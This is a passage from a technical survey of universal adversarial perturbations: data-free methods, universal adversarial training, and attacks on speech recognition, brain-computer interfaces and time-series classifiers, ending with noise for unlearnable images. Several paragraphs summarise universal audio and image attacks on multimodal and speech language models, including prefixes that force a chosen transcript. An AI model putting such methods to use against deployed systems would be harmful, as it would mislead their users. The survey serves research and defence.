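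*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) uses the unfinished pattern as a source of training images. The method adds random noise to the pattern, crops and enlarges random regions, and optimizes the pattern to over-activate the network's layers on these crops. The crops are useful because the network assigns different regions of a UAP to different classes. In one case it labelled a whole pattern "safe" and parts of it "brain coral" and "puck". The method fooled five ImageNet networks on 89.95% of images on average. It fooled ResNet-152 on 85.65% of images, slightly more than DM-UAP did using 500 real photographs.

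Researchers are also building UAPs for models that take both images and text. *Semantic Router* (2025) suggests that this may need few images, though ten were too few in one setting. A perturbation computed from ten images for the model LLaVA succeeded almost every time on those ten but on only 10% of test images. With 50 images, success on test images rose to 95%, though there were only 20 test images. *LAMP* (2026) computes perturbations on one such model, for tasks with several images, and applies them to other models. Its success rates are about 19.5% above those of earlier methods on average. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) searches for patterns with an evolutionary algorithm, which it describes as a seldom explored approach to universal attacks.

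*LymphNode* (2026) uses a data-free UAP to lock a model against unauthorized use, rather than to protect data. The model's owner knows which network the pattern has to disable and may not want to gather data to make it, whereas a data owner has plenty of data but doesn't know which network someone will train on it.

### Training while the pattern keeps changing

Adversarial training hardens a network by training it on attacked inputs. For UAPs, Shafahi and colleagues pose it as

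min over θ, max over v, of the average of L(θ, xᵢ + v, yᵢ).

For each mini-batch, the procedure adds the current v to every image and updates the network's parameters to lower the loss. It then updates v to raise the loss, projects it, and carries it over to the next batch. The single v needs one gradient step per batch, so training takes about twice as long as usual. A faster variant computes both updates from the same gradient calculation and adds almost no time.

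This procedure never trains the network on an unaltered CIFAR-10 image. Even so, clean test accuracy was 93.50% when the perturbation was updated with a sign-based rule and 94.28% with ADAM, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Accuracy on images carrying a newly computed UAP rose from 9.2% to more than 91%. The clean accuracy is discouraging for a data owner, because adding a shared perturbation to every training image lowered it by less than two percentage points.

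Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a pattern changed by such small updates could keep up with the changing network. They split each mini-batch into groups called heaps and computed a fresh perturbation for each heap with several PGD steps. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they further trained a network with 77.57% clean accuracy, using only perturbed images in heaps of 32. Clean accuracy fell to 72.74%, while the smallest cap at which a UAP could make the network misclassify 75% of images rose from 8.4 to about 25.6.

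They also point out that a universal perturbation can't weaken the features of a particular image, because it is computed without knowing which images it will be added to. A perturbation made for one image can, for instance, blur the edge of a windowsill, but a shared one can only add structure of its own. If so, it leaves most of an image's content in place for a network to learn from.

In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) noticed that a single pattern harms some classes more than others. On a CIFAR-10 network, their UAP reduced accuracy for every class except birds. They therefore kept a separate pattern for each class during training and updated each one to increase the network's loss. The table gives percentage accuracies for wide residual networks and one AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

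| Perturbation during training | Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, perturbed training | Under a new UAP | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared pattern, sign update | CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 93.50 | 91.8 | Shafahi and colleagues |
| One shared pattern, cheaper variant | CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 93.5 | 86.1 | Shafahi and colleagues |
| One pattern per image, PGD | CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 87.25 | 86.1 | Shafahi and colleagues |
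| One pattern per class | CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 94.8 | Benz and colleagues |
| One shared pattern | CIFAR-100 | 81.9 | 76.0 | 71.8 | Benz and colleagues |
| One pattern per class | CIFAR-100 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 74.0 | Benz and colleagues |
| One shared pattern (AlexNet) | ImageNet | 56.4 | 49.5 | 42.0 | Shafahi and colleagues |

Clean accuracy drops more on the datasets with more classes, by nearly seven points for AlexNet. All of these drops are too small for someone who wants to make data unusable.

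The noise in the table, however, keeps changing in response to the network, so these results are poor evidence about noise that an owner adds once and never changes. Training with a new PGD perturbation for each image at every step left 87.25% clean accuracy. Fowl's team computed PGD noise for each image once, on an already trained surrogate, and a network trained on the result had 6.25% accuracy. The cap on the noise was the same, though the networks differed. Class-wise noise shows a similar gap, with 94.9% here and 13.58% for the fixed loss-lowering patterns of Tao's team.

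In the sign-based version, the shared pattern changes quickly. Each step moves every value by the full cap, 8, and the projection then clips the result to between −8 and 8. Two steps can move a value from one end of the range to the other, and training on CIFAR-10 lasted 80,000 steps. The network therefore trained on many patterns in succession and had little opportunity to adapt to any one of them.

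### A common shift and a class-coded mark

A simple case shows why it matters whether noise is shared or class-wise, and whether it is fixed. Suppose each example is a single number, and two equally common classes are normally distributed around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best rule puts a threshold at 0. An example falls on the wrong side only if it is more than two standard deviations from its class's centre towards the other class, which happens about 2.3% of the time.

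Adding 0.5 to every training example, as a fixed shared perturbation would, moves the centres to −0.5 and 1.5 and the learned threshold to 0.5. The clean test data is unchanged, so its lower class is now three standard deviations from the threshold, with an error rate of 0.1%, while its upper class is only one away, with an error rate of 15.9%. The average error rate is 8%.

That is more than three times the original error, but it is easy to repair. Adding 0.5 to each test example, or moving the threshold back to 0, restores the 2.3%. The shift left the difference between the classes intact, and the learner found it. A smaller shift does much less damage: with 0.1 in place of 0.5, the clean error is about 2.5%. (For real images the comparison with the cap is less direct, because a UAP combines thousands of small changes in a direction to which the surrogate is sensitive.)

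If the shift alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 during training, the best threshold stays at 0 and the clean error at 2.3%. An evolving pattern may therefore do less harm than a fixed one, so results from universal adversarial training could underestimate the effect of a fixed UAP on a new network.

A class-coded mark instead leaves the first number unchanged and adds a second number to each example. The mark is always 0 in clean data, but in the training data it is −0.5 for the lower class and +0.5 for the upper class. A learner can therefore classify the training data perfectly using only the sign of the mark, whereas the first number still gives 2.3% error. On clean data every mark is 0, so this rule cannot distinguish the classes and is wrong half the time. Shifting the test data back won't help, because the rule doesn't use the first number.

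The mark doesn't always cause this failure. A rule that adds the two numbers also separates the training data very well. On clean data the mark contributes nothing, so this rule classifies by the first number alone and its error is again 2.3%. The harm depends on how little the learned rule uses the original feature. Gradient training tends to leave that feature underused when the mark is easier to learn, because once the mark has brought the loss close to zero, little gradient remains to improve the use of other features.

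This also explains why the class-wise patterns of Benz and colleagues did not become shortcuts, although every training image carried its class's pattern. Each update changed the patterns to raise the network's loss. If the learner in the example began to treat +0.5 as a sign of the upper class, the next update would push that class's mark towards −0.5. Because the mark changes whenever the network relies on it, relying on it can't keep the loss low for long, and the network has to keep learning from the photographs.

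### Training with fixed patterns

The first UAP paper tested something closer to training on a fixed pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten UAPs for VGG-F in advance, then trained the finished network for five more epochs, or passes through the training data. Each image had an even chance of staying clean or receiving a pattern from the pool. A new UAP computed for the resulting network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% for the original network. Repeating the procedure with ten new patterns gave 80.0%, so further rounds did not help. The error rate on clean images rose only slightly.

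The patterns in this test had a fixed direction, but the researchers scaled the pattern for each image to the smallest size that fooled the classifier. They report that this led to less overfitting than adding the same pattern to every image at the same size, which is what a data owner would do. They also suggest that overfitting to the perturbed data may explain the small rise in clean error. Both remarks fit the example of the common shift, in which a learner adjusts to the particular shift in its training data. Mummadi and colleagues likewise suspect that networks overfit to a fixed set of UAPs, which would explain why the defence gave so little protection against new ones.

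More recent defences avoid training on UAPs. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that images carrying a UAP had abnormally low entropy in the deep layers of a network, as if a few strong features dominated the decision. Entropy here measures how evenly activity is spread over the units of a layer. Democratic Training changes clean images in small steps to lower this entropy, without computing any UAP, and then fine-tunes the network to label both the altered and the clean images correctly. It needs a set of clean images at most 5% the size of the original training set.

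The defence was tested mainly on targeted UAPs, which push images towards one label chosen by the attacker. Over seven networks, their average success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The protection is weaker when attackers respond to it. New UAPs computed for six of the repaired networks succeeded 23.6% of the time on average. For untargeted UAPs, which most of this research uses, the fooling rate fell from 90.7% to 30.0%, and for one network the entropy measurements did not clearly separate clean images from perturbed ones.

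*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) notes that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean samples, and comparisons by Sun and colleagues support this. Fine-tuning on ordinary adversarial examples, each with its own perturbation, lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. They also repeated the 2017 method, with ten precomputed UAPs and a 50% chance of perturbing each image. This left clean accuracy unchanged on average, but the targeted attacks still succeeded 22.3% of the time. Both this test and the 2017 one started with networks that could already classify clean images and kept training them on some unaltered images, so even a perturbation that could mislead a new network might not have visibly lowered their accuracy.

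## Universal perturbations for speech, brain signals and other time series

An image classifier takes inputs of one fixed size, so a UAP for images needs only one value for each colour of each pixel. Recordings of speech, brain activity or electric current are measurements over time and raise problems that photographs don't, but researchers have found UAPs for most of these signals. All the attacks in this section target models that have finished training.

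### Length, timing and loudness

Recordings vary in length. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech, a two-second recording has 32,000 values and a seven-second one has 112,000. An attacker can compute one long pattern, cut it to fit shorter recordings and leave the end of longer ones unchanged. Alternatively, the attacker can compute a short pattern, repeat it until it covers the whole recording and cut off the excess, a method called repeat-and-clip.

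Aligning the perturbation with the signal is a separate problem. An attacker can line the pattern up with the top left corner of a photograph, but a person may start speaking at any moment, so the same part of the pattern can fall on a vowel in one recording and on silence in another.

Most attacks that compute a perturbation for each input also can't be used on live signals. An attacker would need to hear a whole spoken command before computing its perturbation, and by then the sound has already reached the microphone. A UAP can be prepared in advance and played while the person speaks. It may therefore be the only practical option for live signals, whereas its main advantage for images is that it saves computation.

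Finally, researchers measure the size of audio noise in decibels, and they use different formulas. One compares the peaks of the pattern v and the speech x:

20 · log₁₀( max|v| / max|x| ).

This is negative when the pattern is quieter than the speech, and lower values mean quieter noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares total energy instead:

10 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂² / ‖v‖₂² ).

Here higher values mean quieter noise. Suppose the speech has a peak of 1 but a typical (root-mean-square) value of 0.1, and every value of the pattern is +0.01 or −0.01. The first formula gives −40 dB and the second gives 20 dB for the same sound.

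### A 200-millisecond pattern against speaker recognition

A speaker recognition model identifies who is talking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition*, attacked a model called SincNet on two collections of recorded speech, TIMIT with 462 speakers and LibriSpeech with 2,484. Instead of optimizing a single pattern, they trained a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into patterns. Each training step works as follows:

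1. Draw 100 random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. Let the generator turn them into 3,200 values, which is 200 milliseconds of sound.
3. Add these to a 200-millisecond slice of speech and run SincNet on the result.
4. Update the generator, and not SincNet, to make the attack more successful and the pattern quieter.

Success is measured as SincNet's highest score for a wrong speaker minus its score for the right one. Increases in this gap beyond 10 don't count, a limit like the one that Shafahi and colleagues put on each image's loss. A weight λ sets how heavily loudness is penalized, with no hard cap on loudness and no projection. A higher λ generally gives a quieter pattern.

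Each new draw of random numbers gives a different pattern, and the attacker can apply any one pattern to all recordings. At test time, the researchers repeated the pattern to fill each recording and cut off the excess. A 3.1-second recording, for example, gets fifteen full copies of the pattern and half of another.

The table shows how success trades off against distortion. Sentence error is the share of recordings that SincNet attributes to the wrong speaker. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) is a standard algorithm that estimates how good altered speech sounds by comparing it with the original, on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5.

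| Dataset | λ | Sentence error | Reported SNR | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | no attack | 1.52% | – | – |
| TIMIT | 500 | 97.5% | 44.13 dB | 2.13 |
| TIMIT | 1,500 | 97.0% | 49.87 dB | 3.00 |
| TIMIT | 2,500 | 92.4% | 50.49 dB | 2.79 |
| LibriSpeech | no attack | 0.30% | – | – |
| LibriSpeech | 1,500 | 99.7% | 28.87 dB | 2.09 |
| LibriSpeech | 2,500 | 96.3% | 31.15 dB | 2.33 |
| LibriSpeech | 3,500 | 94.7% | 33.68 dB | 2.54 |

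The best compromise on TIMIT raised sentence error from 1.52% to 97.0% with a PESQ of 3.00, which the researchers describe as noticeable but not intrusive. Raising λ further made the pattern slightly quieter but lowered PESQ, so energy alone doesn't determine how bad the noise sounds.

Li and colleagues print the SNR as 10 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖v‖₂), without the squares, which gives half the standard decibel figure. If they computed it that way, their 49.87 dB would be 99.74 dB on the standard scale, and the pattern would have about a hundred-thousandth of the speech's amplitude. That is smaller than the steps between values in ordinary 16-bit audio, and it is hard to reconcile with noise that listeners would notice. The missing squares are probably a misprint, but this can't be confirmed from the paper, so its decibel figures are a poor basis for comparison with other papers.

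The researchers also made targeted patterns for five speakers in each dataset. Each pattern pushes every recording towards one chosen speaker. These succeeded 97.2% of the time on average on TIMIT but 64.1% on LibriSpeech, a drop the researchers attribute to the larger number of speakers. Success on LibriSpeech ranged from 40.8% for one target speaker to 95.5% for another, so the choice of target evidently matters too.

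Random noise also causes sentence errors if it is loud enough, so a high sentence error doesn't by itself show that the generator learned anything. Li and colleagues therefore compared their patterns with random noise at equal SNR on TIMIT. The 200-millisecond patterns did better than the noise, but above 52 dB the 600-millisecond patterns may do worse. The researchers suspect that longer patterns needed more training, since every length had the same number of epochs. The targeted results are stronger evidence, even the weak ones on LibriSpeech, because random noise would not be expected to favour one chosen speaker out of 2,484.

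### Playing the pattern in a room

Adding a perturbation by playing it near a microphone is harder than adding it to an audio file, because the microphone also picks up reflections from walls and furniture. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, simulated these distortions while computing a one-second pattern, which they repeated and cropped to fit each recording. Their model distinguished 109 speakers, and they computed a separate targeted pattern for each speaker.

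Without any room effects, the patterns succeeded 99.95% of the time on average at a peak level of −18.84 dB and 83.82% at −33.96 dB. In a simulated room, success at the louder level fell to 1.33%. When the researchers included 100 simulated positions of loudspeaker and microphone in the optimization, it rose to 90.19% on 20 new positions. All the positions were in one simulated room of 5 by 5 by 3 metres, so the test doesn't show how well the patterns would work in another room. Preparing an attack took about 0.015 seconds, compared with at least 15 seconds for a method that computes a new perturbation for each recording. (That is a thousandfold speedup, although the paper gives it as a hundredfold.)

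*Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested a universal perturbation physically. Speaker verification systems often ask the person to read out a new text each time, and they may reject a recording played through a loudspeaker. The attacker spoke the text aloud while a separate device played the perturbation. The system accepted the attacker as the target speaker in every trial, and the word error rate on the spoken text rose by only 3.55%, so the text check would still usually pass.

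### Speech transcription

Fooling rate is too lenient a measure for speech recognition, because a single misspelled word would count as a success. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) counts an attack as successful only if the character error rate exceeds 50%. This rate is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the original transcription into the new one, divided by the length of the original. Turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" replaces one of thirteen characters, an error rate of about 8%, so it would not count as a success.

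They adapted the image-by-image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to DeepSpeech, an open-source transcription model. They couldn't use DeepFool directly because a transcription model has decision boundaries at every moment of the recording, not just one set for the whole input. Instead, they took gradient-sign steps that made the original transcription less likely, stopping when more than half of its characters had changed. The pattern was about nine seconds long. They cut it to fit shorter recordings and left the rest of longer ones unchanged.

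At a peak level of about −32 dB, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking in it, the pattern succeeded on 89.06% of unseen recordings, and at −42 dB on 56.13%. Random noise with the same peak limit did far worse. Transferring the −32 dB pattern to WaveNet, a different kind of transcription model, roughly halved its success rate to 42.05%, as transfer often did for images.

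UAPs for newer transcription models have needed much louder noise. *DUAP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026) computed one pattern to both disrupt transcription and impersonate a chosen speaker, using OpenAI's Whisper as the surrogate for transcription. The pattern disrupted 100% of Whisper's transcriptions and between 60% and 84% of those by three commercial services. But its SNR was −6.96 dB, so the noise had about five times the energy of the speech. In the same test, two earlier universal attacks on transcription had SNRs of −10.22 and −21.83 dB, while two universal attacks on speaker recognition needed much less noise, with SNRs of 11.89 and 21.73 dB.

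An automatic quality model rated speech altered by the DUAP pattern 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5, although the paper describes the pattern as imperceptible. The researchers added a penalty meant to keep listeners from hearing the noise beneath the speech, but leaving the penalty out changed the SNR by less than 0.1 dB and the rating by less than 0.01.

Other recent work also suggests that universal perturbations for audio, like those for images, must be larger than perturbations made for a single input. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which aims to protect speakers' privacy, notes that universal audio perturbations still need to be large and so degrade the sound. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that imperceptible UAPs against models that remove background noise from speech reduced quality slightly at most.

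Some attackers avoid the alignment problem by putting the pattern in front of the speech. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) computed prefixes of around one second for 13 open-source transcription models. One type of prefix makes the transcript begin with a chosen phrase, and it worked 97.6% of the time on average. Another replaces the whole transcript with a chosen sentence. It works on models that write a transcript word by word and stop at an end marker. The prefix makes the model write the chosen sentence and then the marker, so the model never transcribes the actual speech. This succeeded 93.4% of the time on digital files and 89.5% through loudspeakers. These prefixes are universal, but they aren't UAPs in the strict sense, because they leave the speech unaltered.

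*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) also uses prefixes to attack language models that take spoken input, and adds attacks that take effect only when the speaker is of a certain gender or speaks a certain language. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) aims its universal attack at the encoder, which converts sound into the internal representation the language model uses.

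### Brain signals

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A brain-computer interface classifies short stretches of this recording, called trials, to let a person type or steer a wheelchair without moving. Attackers face the same timing problem as with speech, because a trial is over before they can compute a perturbation from it and add it to the signal.

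Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019) were the first to compute UAPs for EEG classifiers, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*. They used the DeepFool-based algorithm and a new method that raises the average loss over batches of trials, like the mini-batch ascent that Shafahi and colleagues used on images. The new method doesn't need correct labels because it can use the model's own predictions instead.

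The table shows results for two of their three networks, trained and tested on the same people. The P300 dataset records the brain's response to a rare image the person is watching for. The feedback dataset contains responses to good and bad feedback, and the imagined-movement dataset has four classes: left hand, right hand, feet and tongue. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class, so guessing scores 50% on the first two datasets and 25% on the third.

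| Dataset and network | Clean | Random noise | DeepFool-based UAP | Average-loss UAP | Average-loss UAP, same for all electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, EEGNet | 79% | 79% | 51% | 50% | 66% |
| P300, ShallowCNN | 75% | 74% | 62% | 51% | 72% |
| Feedback, EEGNet | 73% | 64% | 51% | 50% | 58% |
| Feedback, ShallowCNN | 68% | 67% | 57% | 53% | 61% |
| Imagined movement, EEGNet | 61% | 48% | 29% | 25% | 37% |
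| Imagined movement, ShallowCNN | 74% | 68% | 29% | 25% | 74% |

The average-loss method brings every network down to chance level or close to it. Random noise with the same cap has a much smaller effect, although it lowers EEGNet's score by 13 points on imagined movement. The gap between the two kinds of UAP is harder to interpret because the settings were unequal. The DeepFool-based algorithm stopped at 80% success or after ten passes through the data, while the average-loss method aimed for 100% and could make up to 500 passes.

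Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. On the P300 data, the UAP cut EEGNet's accuracy from 81% to 17%, far below the 50% one might expect from guessing between two classes. It did so by pushing nearly all trials into the rarer class, which is the most efficient way to cause errors when most trials belong to the other class.

Liu and colleagues also computed smaller targeted patterns that cover only some electrodes and part of a trial. During optimization they placed each pattern at random positions, so that an attacker would not need to know when a trial starts. These patterns still worked, but smaller ones were less effective.

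In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) focus mainly on the need to act before the signal is complete. They attacked spellers, which let people type by looking at characters on a screen, using fixed patterns built in advance from training data. Timing matters more for one of the two spellers they studied than for the other.

In a P300 speller, the rows and columns of a character grid flash in turn, and the brain responds when the character the person wants lights up. The attacker adds a 350-millisecond pattern to the brain signal whenever the row or column of a character the attacker chose flashes, so that the classifier detects a response to that flash. The speller then typed the attacker's character more than 90% of the time on average. But the success rate fell quickly when the pattern came late, and a pattern that wasn't synchronized with the flashes had about the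 same effect as random noise.

In the other speller, all 40 characters flicker at once, each at its own frequency, and the brain signal oscillates at the frequency of the character the person is watching. The pattern adds a faint oscillation at the frequency of the character the attacker wants typed. It tolerated delays fairly well, probably because a delay changes only the phase of a steady oscillation, and the speller recognises the oscillation at any phase by comparing the signal with both a sine and a cosine at each frequency. The researchers tested the attack on the eight people, out of 35, for whom the speller worked best, and it succeeded 70% to 100% of the time for six of them.

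*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, describes an attacker who computes a UAP once and injects it continuously without observing any trial. This attack would work much better against the flicker speller than against the P300 speller, where the attacker has to know when each flash occurs.

### Sensor readings and forecasts

Adversarial attacks also work on time series with no connection to people. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers for 85 datasets, including electricity use and measurements that distinguish two kinds of coffee bean. FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average, and an iterated version reduced it by 56.89%. Each series received its own perturbation, so the results provide little direct evidence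 about UAPs, but they do show that short series are harder to attack. A dataset whose series had only 24 values was the second most resistant, which fits the explanation by Goodfellow and his co-authors that many tiny changes add up.

A forecasting model predicts the next values of a time series from a window of recent ones. Unlike images, these windows overlap, so adding the same pattern to every window can change a single value in conflicting ways. Suppose one window covers Monday to Wednesday, the next covers Tuesday to Thursday, and an attacker adds (0.1, −0.2, 0.3) to each. Tuesday's value goes down by 0.2 in the first window and up by 0.1 in the second, although the real series has only one value for Tuesday. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) therefore requires the change at each point in time to be the same in every window that includes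 it.

Anyone who alters a series before someone else cuts it into windows faces the same restriction. Repeating a short pattern along the whole series satisfies it, since each value then changes only once. But windows will start at different points in the pattern, so the pattern has to work from any of them.

### The Universal Fourier Attack

In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) designed a pattern with this property. They imagined an attacker playing it on a loop in the background while someone else records at unpredictable times. They also restricted it to frequencies in the original data, because a defender can easily filter out others.

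The method represents the pattern by its Fourier coefficients, which give the strength and phase of each frequency in it. For each training example, it does the following:

1. Choose a random time shift t and multiply coefficient k by e^(i·2πkt/T), where T is the length of the pattern.
2. Convert the coefficients back into an ordinary signal and add it to the example.
3. Run the trained classifier on the result.
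4. Update the coefficients to raise the classifier's loss and to lower a penalty on unwanted frequencies.

The multiplication in the first step moves the pattern forward in time, and whatever passes the end reappears at the beginning. For example, shifting (3, 1, −2, 0) by one place gives (0, 3, 1, −2). The shift changes the phase of each frequency but not its strength, so it doesn't add new frequencies.

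The penalty applies wherever a coefficient of the altered signal exceeds a limit of twice its original size. For most of the training, the penalty is the size of the excess, which gives too little weight to faint frequencies. If the original coefficient is 10 and the altered one is 25, the excess over the limit of 20 is 5. If they are 0.1 and 0.5, the excess over the limit of 0.2 is only 0.3, although the altered coefficient is five times the original. For the last fifth of the training, the penalty is the excess in decibels instead, which is about 1.9 in the first case and 8.0 in the second.

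Coda and colleagues tested the attack on one-second recordings of ten spoken commands and on the electrical signals that 20 household devices emit unintentionally. The baselines were FGSM and an ordinary UAP. The ordinary UAP is a fair baseline here because it is also a single fixed pattern meant to fool an already trained classifier. It lacks only the features the researchers wanted to evaluate, and they also tested their own method with each feature removed. Some researchers later used a UAP as training-data noise for time series, where it is a less natural baseline.

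Success is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack makes wrong, which is a stricter measure than the fooling rate. At an SNR of 10 dB, the attack succeeded on 30% to 37% of the spoken commands, wherever in the loop the recording began. Without the random shifts in training, it succeeded on 35% when the pattern and recording started together, and on less than 15% otherwise. On the device signals, success stayed between 70% and 73% for all starting points. The random shifts therefore make the attack tolerant of timing, and on speech they barely lower its success rate.

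The frequency restriction helped the attack stay effective after filtering. The researchers adjusted the volume of each attack so that all had similar success at the highest cutoff, then removed more and more of the high frequencies. On speech, the baselines' success rate fell from 40% to below 20% once the filter removed everything above 500 Hz, while the Fourier attack's stayed at 32% or more. Without the frequency penalty, the Fourier attack's success rate fell along with the baselines'.

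The Fourier attack was also harder to detect. One way to detect adversarial inputs is to alter them slightly, for example by MP3 compression, and check whether the model's output changes unusually much. A detection score of 0.5 means the check does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates adversarial inputs from clean ones perfectly. Over four such checks on speech, the average score was 0.57 for the Fourier attack, 0.83 for the ordinary UAP and 0.72 for FGSM. The low score on speech could partly reflect the attack's modest success there, because inputs that don't fool the model may behave like clean ones. That can't explain the result on device signals, where the attack succeeded on more than 70% of inputs and the detection score still averaged only 0.56.

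The ordinary UAP did better in one test, in which the researchers added the patterns computed for the spoken-command classifier to speech at an SNR of 5 dB and gave the result to the transcription model Deep Speech.

| Added to the speech | Deep Speech accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.30% |
| Random noise | 36.64% |
| Universal Fourier Attack | 34.72% |
| Ordinary UAP | 28.91% |
| FGSM | 26.24% |
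| Universal Fourier Attack without the decibel penalty | 18.47% |

The full method was barely more harmful than random noise, but without the final phase of training it was the most harmful of all. The stricter frequency limit keeps the pattern closest to the natural spectrum of speech but apparently removes most of its ability to transfer. All of these tests added the pattern digitally. DeSmet, Girard and colleagues (2023), who republished the results as a laboratory report, list a test in a real environment as future work.

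## The 2021 comparison of universal and error-minimizing noise on images

The 2021 ICLR study that introduced unlearnable examples also brought the UAP algorithm into data protection. Huang and colleagues tested whether noise that lowers a model's loss protects images better than random noise or noise that raises the loss. They tried each kind in a sample-wise and a class-wise form. For class-wise error-maximizing noise, they used the procedure that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used to build UAPs.

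### One universal pattern for each class

This baseline consists of ten patterns, one per class. Huang's team computed them using a trained ResNet-18 and 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, about 1,000 per class, then added each pattern to every training image of its class. They never applied the same pattern to all ten classes, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about a UAP in the strict sense.

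Benz and colleagues point out that class-wise UAPs are useless in practice for attacking a finished model, because the attacker would need to know an image's correct class to choose the pattern. A data owner usually knows the labels. Class-wise UAPs are also stronger than a single UAP. In Benz and colleagues' tests, class-wise UAPs cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to around 10% or less in every class, including birds, which a single UAP had spared. So if class-wise UAPs spoil training better than a single UAP, the reason could be either their strength or their link to the label.

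Huang and colleagues describe in one sentence how they made the baseline and give no fooling rates for the ten patterns, so it is unclear how strong the patterns were.

### How error-minimizing noise is made

Error-minimizing noise comes from two nested minimizations:

min over θ of the average of [ min over δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner minimization looks for noise that lowers the loss on each image, and the outer one trains the surrogate on the noisy images. Adversarial training has a maximum in place of the inner minimum. For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

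1. Start with an untrained ResNet-18.
2. Train it for ten steps on small batches of images, with their current noise added.
3. Go through all the images. For each one, take 20 PGD steps that lower the surrogate's loss, changing each pixel value by 0.8/255 per step and keeping the noise within 8/255.
4. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the noisy images. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to step 2.

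Twenty steps of 0.8 add up to 16, enough to move a value from −8 to 8, so one round can completely replace an image's noise.

In the class-wise variant, all images of a class share one pattern:

min over θ and δ₁, …, δ₁₀ of the average of L(θ, xᵢ + δ_y, yᵢ), with y = yᵢ.

Huang and colleagues took one PGD step per image instead of 20, so that the pattern for each class wouldn't overfit to a particular image. Each step changes the pattern for the whole class, and the next image of that class continues from there. They used 20% of the training set, as for the UAP baseline, and stopped at an error rate of 10%. Their published code stores the result as ten arrays, each with three colour values for 32 by 32 pixels. Generating this noise takes about 10% as long as training a model normally, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise.

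The surrogate gets only a few training steps per round because more training makes the noise less effective. This is probably because a well-trained network's loss is already low, so noise can reduce it only slightly. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. An untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1, for a loss of 2.3, and noise can remove most of that loss only by carrying information about the label. Results from Tao and colleagues fit this explanation. Training on images with their sample-wise loss-lowering noise, computed on a fully trained network, gave 61.35% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 19.93% for Huang's noise. The two experiments also differ in other settings.

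The formula has no term for clean images, so the method doesn't directly optimize for poor accuracy on them but relies on it as a side effect.

### Accuracy during training

Huang and colleagues added each kind of noise, capped at 8/255, to the entire CIFAR-10 training set and trained new ResNet-18 networks for 60 epochs. Sample-wise random noise and sample-wise error-maximizing noise did not stop the networks from learning.

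Class-wise random patterns and class-wise UAP-based patterns both protected the images, but only after about 15 epochs. Until then the networks learned something useful, so anyone training on the images could use early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that scored best on validation images. Early stopping worked well against the random patterns but less well against the UAP-based ones, where clean test accuracy peaked at about 50%.

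With both forms of error-minimizing noise, accuracy stayed below 23% throughout training, ending at 16.42% for class-wise noise and 19.93% for sample-wise noise. The class-wise noise also worked on three other types of network, limiting their accuracy to between 13.45% and 16.93%.

A year later, *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* repeated part of the comparison with 100 epochs of training and recorded peak as well as final accuracy. All the noise in the table is capped at 8/255.

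| Noise on the training images | Form | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, every pixel separate | class-wise | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| Random, four coloured squares | class-wise | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 33.22% | 19.19% |
| Error-minimizing | sample-wise | 33.77% | 32.83% |
| Error-maximizing, 10 steps | sample-wise | 83.43% | 61.84% |
| Error-maximizing, 100 steps | sample-wise | 45.02% | 11.59% |
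| Error-maximizing, 250 steps | sample-wise | 57.30% | 8.15% |

Error-minimizing noise did not keep accuracy below 23% in this comparison, although the researchers made it with the code from Huang's team. The higher learning rate used to train the networks may be one reason. Class-wise error-minimizing noise still had a peak accuracy only half that of ordinary random noise. Random patterns of four coloured squares had the lowest peak and require no surrogate or optimization, but they are slightly visible.

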